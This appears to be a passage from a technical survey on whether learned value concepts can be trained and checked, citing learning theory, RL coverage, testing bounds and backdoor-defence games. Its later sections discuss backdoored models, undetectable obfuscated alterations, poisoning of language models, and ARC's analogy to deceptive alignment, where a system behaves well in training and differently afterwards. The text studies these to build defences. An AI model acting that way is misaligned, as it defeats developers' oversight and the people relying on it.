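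Joshi and colleagues also describe a class of rules that can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each machine has a table that specifies what to do for every combination of internal state and symbol, with three possible symbols. A learner that sees the full chain can work out the state and symbol at each step and copy the corresponding entry into its own table. With 100 states there are $600^{300}$ possible tables, so about 192,000 chains are enough for 1% error at 99% confidence, however long the machine runs.

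More recent work has focused on how much data this takes. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) shows that whole chains are learnable if and only if the class of single-step rules has finite VC dimension. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) and *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) examine whether learning a long chain takes more examples than learning a single step.

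Training can fail even when the data includes correct intermediate steps. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved that a one-layer transformer can learn a parity in a single gradient update with teacher forcing, where each step is computed from the correct earlier steps. Their network has a fixed component that multiplies two bits, so it only has to find which pairs to multiply. If the network instead uses its own earlier outputs during training, mistakes in the early steps can obscure the training signal for later ones. Kim and Suzuki avoided this by blocking later steps until the earlier ones produced informative outputs, and the network then needed about $\log_2 k$ updates to learn a parity of $k$ features.

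The experiments used parities of 32 bits out of 64, with 100,000 examples. Training on final answers failed completely. Training on the steps without teacher forcing or the filter improved some intermediate predictions, but the final answer stayed at chance. Adding either teacher forcing or the filter was enough for the network to learn the task. Partial success on the steps didn't improve the final answer because a single wrong bit flips a parity. A value judgement that depends mostly on one or two considerations would be less sensitive to errors in the others.

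### What the learner starts with

A good choice of early training cases can make a hard concept easier to learn without any extra labels. For example, a developer could first teach a parity on cases in which each feature is present 90% of the time, then move to balanced cases, where learning the same parity from scratch would have been nearly impossible. This only works if the developer can find or construct cases that are unbalanced in a helpful way.

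A model may also learn an easy task and reuse it. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) describes a one-layer transformer trained on the "even pairs" task, which amounts to checking whether the first and last symbols of a string match. The trained model can then compute the parity of the whole string without further training if it is applied repeatedly, with each answer fed into the next step. This parity uses every symbol, so the model doesn't have to find a hidden subset.

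Pretraining on human writing can supply features, such as an internal representation of fairness, that reduce the remaining problem to finding a few weights. It also exposes the model to arguments and worked explanations, which contain some of the steps behind people's judgements. Pretraining cannot make a pseudorandom function easier to learn if the data are easy to generate and do not depend on the secret key, because the learner could generate such data itself. Human writing clearly depends on human values, so this argument does not rule out a large benefit.

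Developers usually follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries responses and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, asked what the pretrained model (the base model) has to contribute. Their answer depends on its coverage coefficient,

$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)},$$

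where $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the base model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi^*$ is the best policy that does not stray too far from the base model. Roughly, $C$ is the number of responses one has to draw from the base model before a good one turns up by chance.

Learning from few ratings does not require good coverage, since an earlier algorithm needs a number of ratings that does not depend on $C$. But nobody knows how to run that algorithm efficiently. Foster and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any algorithm that does not collect ratings for a sizeable share of all possible responses must draw about $C$ samples, up to a cap set by how far training may depart from the base model. In the hard case, one good response is hidden among a huge number of others, and a learner that does not already know roughly where to look has to keep sampling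 until that response appears.

Their algorithm comes close to this limit. It draws many responses but requests ratings only for pairs whose features differ in ways that earlier ratings have not covered, so extra computation does not require extra human feedback.

Coverage can be much better for single steps than for whole responses. Suppose a good response requires 50 successive choices and the base model makes each correctly half the time. The model then produces the whole response about once in $10^{15}$ attempts. Under a further assumption about the form of the best policy, Foster and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time depends on coverage of each step rather than of whole responses.

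But good coverage is not enough to learn values. A model that answers yes or no at random has a coverage coefficient of at most 2 for any rule about acceptable situations, even a pseudorandom one. The algorithm of Foster and colleagues would not learn a pseudorandom rule, because it assumes differences in reward are a weighted sum of known features. Pretraining has to supply those features as well as a reasonable chance of producing good responses.

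Learning to act can be hard even when prediction is easy. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) considers an agent whose rich observations depend on a small number of hidden states, such as a robot that sees camera images but is never told which room it is in. One task is to predict a quantity that depends only on the room, and another is to find ways of behaving that reach every room.

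For any fixed polynomial, Golowich and colleagues constructed environments in which exploration takes longer than prediction by more than that factor, if a version of the learning parity with noise assumption holds. Prediction in these environments is no harder than learning parities with a little noise, but exploration is at least as hard as learning them with a lot of noise. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can maximise reward in every environment of this general kind, even when given a solver for the prediction problem.

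An accurate reward model therefore does not guarantee that developers can efficiently train a system to behave well. The theorem concerns an agent that has to explore from scratch, so a pretrained model that already behaves sensibly may avoid much of this difficulty.

### Reasons as intermediate labels

The intermediate labels for a parity or a multiplication are obvious. They are less obvious for a value judgement, but the reasons people give are natural candidates. Someone who objects to a hospital releasing a patient's records might say that the patient did not agree, that there was no emergency, and that the hospital released more than the recipient needed. People could label each of these points separately, and a simple rule might then combine the labels into a verdict.

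The reasons people give for a judgement are often not what caused it. In a 1977 study, Nisbett and Wilson describe shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer those further to the right. None spontaneously mentioned position when explaining their choice.

Under the theorems, any sequence of easy steps that leads to the right verdict is enough, even if the person did not follow those steps mentally. A network can likewise learn multiplication from the written method, however people multiply in their heads. The stocking shoppers' reasons fail because the choice does not follow from them. The stockings were identical, so their quality could not explain why shoppers chose one pair over another.

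Reasons cannot remove computational hardness if an efficient program could construct them from the situation and the verdict. For example, a person might say "that would be unfair" after every rejection and "that seems fair" after every approval. A learner that had only the situations and verdicts could add such reasons itself, so any efficient algorithm that used them could be converted into one that works without them.

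Even an incomplete explanation can help a lot if it reveals something about the hidden rule. Suppose a person's verdict is a parity of ten features out of 100, and the person explains each verdict by naming one of the ten at random. The learner will have heard all ten after about 29 explanations on average. If half of the explanations named a random irrelevant feature instead, the learner would hear each relevant feature about 50 times in 1,000 explanations and each irrelevant one about six times, and could still easily tell them apart.

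Systematic omissions do more damage than random errors. If people never mention one of the ten features, the learner only has to try the 91 features they didn't mention. If they never mention five, it has to try about 58 million combinations. A computer can still search these directly, but finding the right one would be difficult with gradient descent.

Written principles work differently, because they describe the rule itself instead of the steps in a particular case. A complete and precise principle would, like a cipher's key, leave nothing to learn. But real principles usually name other concepts that the learner must recognise. "Do not deceive people who rely on you" reduces one judgement to two, whether there is deception and whether someone relies on the speaker. If both are easy to learn, the principle removes most of the difficulty, and developers can collect separate labels for each.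 If either is as hard to learn as the original judgement, the principle only moves the difficulty to that judgement.

Experiments on arithmetic and reasoning show how much correct steps can help. Wies and colleagues cite work by Nye and colleagues in which writing out the calculations raised a model's accuracy on eight-digit addition from about 35% to over 99%. Kim and Suzuki cite a study by Lightman and colleagues in which feedback on each step worked significantly better than feedback on final answers for difficult reasoning problems. People can check whether a step is correct in these tasks, but it is much harder to check a reason behind a moral judgement, so the gains there may not be as large.

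Human explanations also differ from the chains in the theorems in three other ways. They are scarcer than bare verdicts, people reach the same verdict by different routes, and no simple rule fits all the explanations exactly. Joshi and colleagues list the corresponding questions as open problems: how many full chains a learner needs if it has unlimited final answers, whether chains from several rules with the same answers are useful, and how to extend the theory to the agnostic setting.

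Developers can test whether a set of reasons works as intermediate labels by checking whether a model can predict the reasons from the situation, and the verdict from the reasons, on cases outside the training data. Predicting the verdict from "That would be unfair" is trivial, since the phrase restates the verdict, but predicting when a person will say it is exactly as hard as predicting the verdict. A model could not predict the shoppers' remarks about quality from the stockings, because the stockings were identical.

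## Whether a learned concept can be checked

A developer who suspects that a model has learned an easier concept than the intended one can compare the model's predictions with people's judgements of new situations. This test can reveal errors even when the intended concept is computationally hard to learn, because it does not involve learning the concept.

### Random test cases

Let $p$ be the model's true error rate and $\hat{p}$ the share of errors in $n$ independent random test cases. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives

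$$\Pr\left(|\hat{p}-p| \geq t\right) \leq 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Estimating the error to within one percentage point with 99% confidence requires $t = 0.01$ and a right-hand side of at most 0.01, so $n$ must be at least $\ln 200/(2 \times 0.01^2)$, or about 26,500.

One percentage point is far too coarse for rare but serious failures. A model that fails with probability $p$ passes $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. If $p$ is one in a million, this bound falls to 5% when $n = \ln 20/p$, or about 3 million. A developer who sees no failures in 3 million cases can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million. If there is one failure, the developer needs about 4.7 million cases in total to make the same claim.

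Neither number depends on the size of the model or the complexity of the concept. The bounds for learning contain $\ln|H|$ because the learner chooses a hypothesis after seeing the data, whereas testing involves one hypothesis fixed in advance. If a developer compares 1,000 models on the same test cases and keeps the best, the estimates have to hold for all of them at once, which raises the number of cases needed from 26,500 to about 61,000.

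Errors in human labels limit what such tests can establish. If raters mislabel one case in a thousand, a test of 3 million cases would show about 3,000 apparent failures even if the model were perfect. A reporter that predicts what a human would say also passes every test that humans mark, including where the humans are wrong.

### When the cases change

Both calculations assume that the test cases come from the same distribution as the cases the model will face after deployment. Suppose a model fails in every emergency and in no other case, and emergencies make up one test case in a million. If they make up one case in a hundred after deployment, the failure rate rises to 1%. If no kind of case becomes more than $R$ times as common, the failure rate grows by a factor of at most $R$. This factor has no limit if deployment includes cases that could never have appeared in the test.

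A model's rare errors matter more when an optimiser chooses the inputs. If situations are uniformly random strings of 100 bits, a model with a failure rate of one in a million still gets about $10^{24}$ of them wrong. Random testing will rarely hit these situations, but a search may find them. Similarly, Carmichael numbers, which are composite but pass the Fermat primality test for every base coprime to them, are rare among random integers but can be found by search.

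*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax authority that buys a model to screen returns for fraud. The model is 90% accurate on random returns, but its maker has secretly made it pass every return from certain people. If there are few such people, this has almost no effect on the model's average accuracy.

A developer can sometimes correct a model's errors without finding them. Suppose a program for adding numbers modulo $n$ gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$, the developer picks a random $u$ and has the program compute $x+u$, then $y-u$, then the sum of the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so a majority vote over many choices of $u$ is almost always right, even if the program gets $x+y$ wrong when asked directly. Goldwasser and colleagues extend this idea to models whose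 correct labels are close to a linear or polynomial function. Their method requires knowing that the intended concept has such a structure, and a linear concept is easy to learn anyway.

Developers could also collect unlabelled situations from deployment and ask for a guarantee that covers them. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, study learners that must either output a hypothesis with low error on the new distribution or reject that distribution. The learner may not reject the new distribution if it is the same as the training distribution. In a finer version, the learner rejects individual cases instead. It may reject only a small share of cases from the training distribution, and only a small share of the new cases may be both accepted and mislabelled. Klivans and colleagues prove that if nothing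 is known about the distributions, an efficient learner for either version yields one for the other.

Guaranteeing that a learner will recognise doubtful cases can be harder than ordinary learning. A case is doubtful when rules that fit the training data disagree about it, and with many features, a huge number of rules may fit. For example, if every honest reply in the data is also kind, the data do not show which of the two the person cares about, so a new reply that is honest but unkind is doubtful. Linear programming learns a linear threshold rule efficiently, but providing this guarantee for such rules is at least as hard as learning DNF formulas with many terms, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm.

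For linear threshold rules, a learner can avoid this difficulty by choosing situations and asking people about them before the new cases arrive. Assumptions about the training distribution can also help. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives algorithms that learn a neural network and either certify its accuracy on the new distribution or reject that distribution. When the training distribution is bounded, these algorithms take no longer than the best known methods for ordinary learning.

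### Recognising a bad input when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, examine a check that takes place while a model is in use. The checker does not have to find every input that the model gets wrong, only to recognise such an input when it arrives. They describe this as a game between an attacker and a defender over a class $F$ of yes-or-no functions:

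1. The attacker chooses a distribution $D$ and an original function $f$ from $F$.
2. A random draw from $D$ determines an input $x^*$, called the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function $f^*$ from $F$ that disagrees with $f$ on $x^*$, but on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs drawn from $D$.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

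The defender sees the function's complete description and can draw more inputs from $D$. The attacker knows the defender's method. A class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some method wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker.

The defender has a chance only because of the order of these steps. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could take any two functions that differ on one input and call either of them the original. The defender would also have no chance if the attacker saw the random trigger before choosing $f$. For example, if the class consists of the functions that output 1 on exactly one input, the attacker could let $f$ output 1 on $x^*$ and let $f^*$ output 1 on some other random input. Either way, the defender would receive a function that outputs 1 on a random input, together with an unrelated random input, and could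 only guess.

For a defender with unlimited computing power, the result depends almost entirely on $\varepsilon$ and the VC dimension $d$ of the class, which also determines how much data a learner needs. Christiano and colleagues proved that the highest possible confidence is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1-\Theta(d\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. Defence therefore works well when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$.

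The defender wins by learning the function again. It draws about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs, labels them with the function it received, and uses an optimal prediction method to infer the label of the suspicious input. It repeats this many times with fresh inputs, takes a majority vote, and flags the suspicious input if the vote differs from the function's own answer. Each set of random inputs has at most a one-in-five chance of including one on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ. If it includes none, its labels are the same as $f$ would give, so the prediction usually matches $f$'s answer on the trigger.

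With $d = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, each sample contains 200,000 inputs, and the defender loses at most about 1.5% of games. People don't have to label anything, because the function under suspicion supplies the labels.

This method fails when $\varepsilon$ is about $1/d$. The attacker can choose $D$ to be uniform over $d$ inputs that the class shatters and change the label of one. Since every pattern of labels on these inputs matches some concept in the class, the other labels don't reveal the change.

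### Efficient defence

The optimal prediction method takes exponential time, but if the class is efficiently PAC learnable, the defender can use the PAC learner instead, with its error and failure probability both set to $\delta/12$. To lose at most 1% of games, the defender trains 922 hypotheses on separate samples and combines them by vote. So every efficiently PAC-learnable class is efficiently defendable, provided that $\varepsilon$ is below the inverse of some polynomial in $n$ and $1/\delta$. Such classes include checklists and linear threshold rules.

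Christiano and colleagues proved that the class of polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable if one-way functions exist and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2021 how to achieve such obfuscation under well-studied hardness assumptions. Under these assumptions, some attacker can limit every polynomial-time defender to a winning probability at most negligibly above one half, using $f$ and $f^*$ that differ on just one of the $2^n$ inputs. The class has polynomial VC dimension, so a defender with unlimited time would almost always win. The obstacle is therefore computational, as it is in learning these circuits.

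Goldwasser and colleagues recount related cryptographic results showing that some alterations to a model are undetectable by any efficient inspection. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* uses cryptography to prove that, for some language models, no efficient filter can recognise every harmful prompt. Inspection can be hard in the worst case even without cryptography. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers whether a ReLU network has a patch of fixed input values that forces a particular answer whatever the rest of the input is. Deciding this from the weights is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, so it is probably harder than NP-complete problems.

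### Defence without learning

Some defences examine how a function computes its answer instead of learning the function again. One example uses decision trees, which test one feature at a time until they reach an answer. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 endpoints and inputs are uniformly random. An endpoint that is $k$ tests deep receives a fraction $2^{-k}$ of the inputs, so at most 0.1% of inputs need 20 or more tests.

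Suppose that $f$ reaches its verdict on the trigger after $a$ questions and $f^*$ after $b$. Every input that matches the trigger on the features in those questions gets the same two conflicting verdicts, so $\varepsilon$ is at least $2^{-(a+b)}$. If the alteration affects fewer than one input in $2^{40}$ (about a trillion), then $a+b$ is more than 40. The attacker chose $f$ before the trigger was drawn, so $a$ is almost certainly below 20, which means that $b$ is above 20. The defender can therefore detect the trigger by counting the questions and raising the alarm if there are 20 or more.

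This takes no longer than evaluating the tree once, so it is much faster than learning. That does not prove that trees are defendable but not learnable, because no one knows whether an efficient algorithm can learn them from uniformly random examples. An efficient algorithm can learn them if it can request labels for inputs it chooses, and a defender who has the tree can supply those labels.

Christiano and colleagues describe an artificial class that is defendable but not learnable. Its functions take their values from an enormous random table that every program may consult. Any two functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no altered function that nearly matches the original, and the defender wins by default. No efficient learner can predict the functions' values. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that pseudorandom functions could replace the random table.

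*Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists finding a natural class of concepts that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable as a central theoretical challenge. There seems to be no published solution yet. Training sometimes captures a concept without any guarantee that it will, and if the concept belonged to such a class, developers could still recognise inputs on which someone had altered the learned concept.

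Christiano and colleagues suggest polynomial-size Boolean formulas as a candidate for a class that is hard to learn but defendable. Kearns and Valiant proved that these formulas are hard to learn if RSA is secure, but nobody knows whether they are defendable. One possible check is to look for a gate receiving a combination of inputs that it almost never receives on random data. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. It differs from a very simple formula on only one input, yet on random data each of its gates receives every possible combination at least one-eighth of the time. A defender might have to rewrite the formula to detect the alteration.

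Examining a network's internal computation might also reduce the need for huge tests. A developer using random sampling would need about 3 trillion cases without a failure to bound the failure rate at one in a trillion. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about research at the Alignment Research Center, reports that methods which use a network's internals can estimate small probabilities better than naive sampling. The researchers conjecture that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that uses the network's structure can do at least as well. They have since turned to simple networks with random weights, which are very different from trained reward models. According to *Returning to ARC*, the centre aims to find mechanistic explanations of what networks do and use them to detect misalignment.

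### When training takes the attacker's place

Ordinary training has no attacker, but ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that the game is meant to represent a system that behaves well in training so that it can behave differently later. The altered function corresponds to this system, and the original to one that behaves well everywhere. An alteration that affected far more than one case in $d$ would probably show up often during training, which would remove it. (For neural networks, $d$ is similar to the number of parameters.) The remaining alterations should therefore be rare enough for a defender with unlimited computing power to catch.

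But the trigger here is whatever the system treats as evidence that training is over. Because this trigger is not random, the defender's random samples may not protect against it. ARC also expects that learning a new model from scratch could lead to the same problem.

The method is even less suitable for a reward model that has learned an easier concept by accident. If the model differs from the intended concept in a simple, regular way, a defender that relearns it will get the same easy concept, and the vote will match the model's answers. The defence detects answers that are inconsistent with the rest of the function, so it cannot detect that the whole function is wrong.

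In another respect, ordinary training is less dangerous than the attacker in the game, who can write any function directly. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a hidden rule that enters a model only through its training labels. The proof treats the training procedure as a learning algorithm. Anyone can run it on labelled examples of the rule and then check on which inputs the trained model follows the rule. So if training efficiently installs the rule, a checker with the same number of labelled examples can recover it, and training cannot install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn.

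Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the hidden rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's success at installing the rule and the defender's success at recovering it rose together. When the rule depended on a secret protected by a problem similar to learning with errors, neither did better than chance.

A reward model that learns only from human labels is in a similar position, so it should not learn a rule from them that no efficient checker could learn. But the theorem requires the training and test cases to come from the same distribution, and it assumes the checker has labelled examples of cases where the rule applies. Kaneko notes that access to a model's weights does not by itself provide such examples. To find where a reward model differs from what people value, a developer would need correct human judgements of the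 cases where the two differ, and in the vault example people cannot provide them.

Developers have evidence that the defender in the game lacks, because they can observe the whole training process. In the negative result about circuits, the attacker uses a secret key, and a defender who had that key could easily detect the alteration. ARC suggests studying versions of the game in which the defender can see the attacker's computation, to find out whether a record of training could help detect alterations as the key does.
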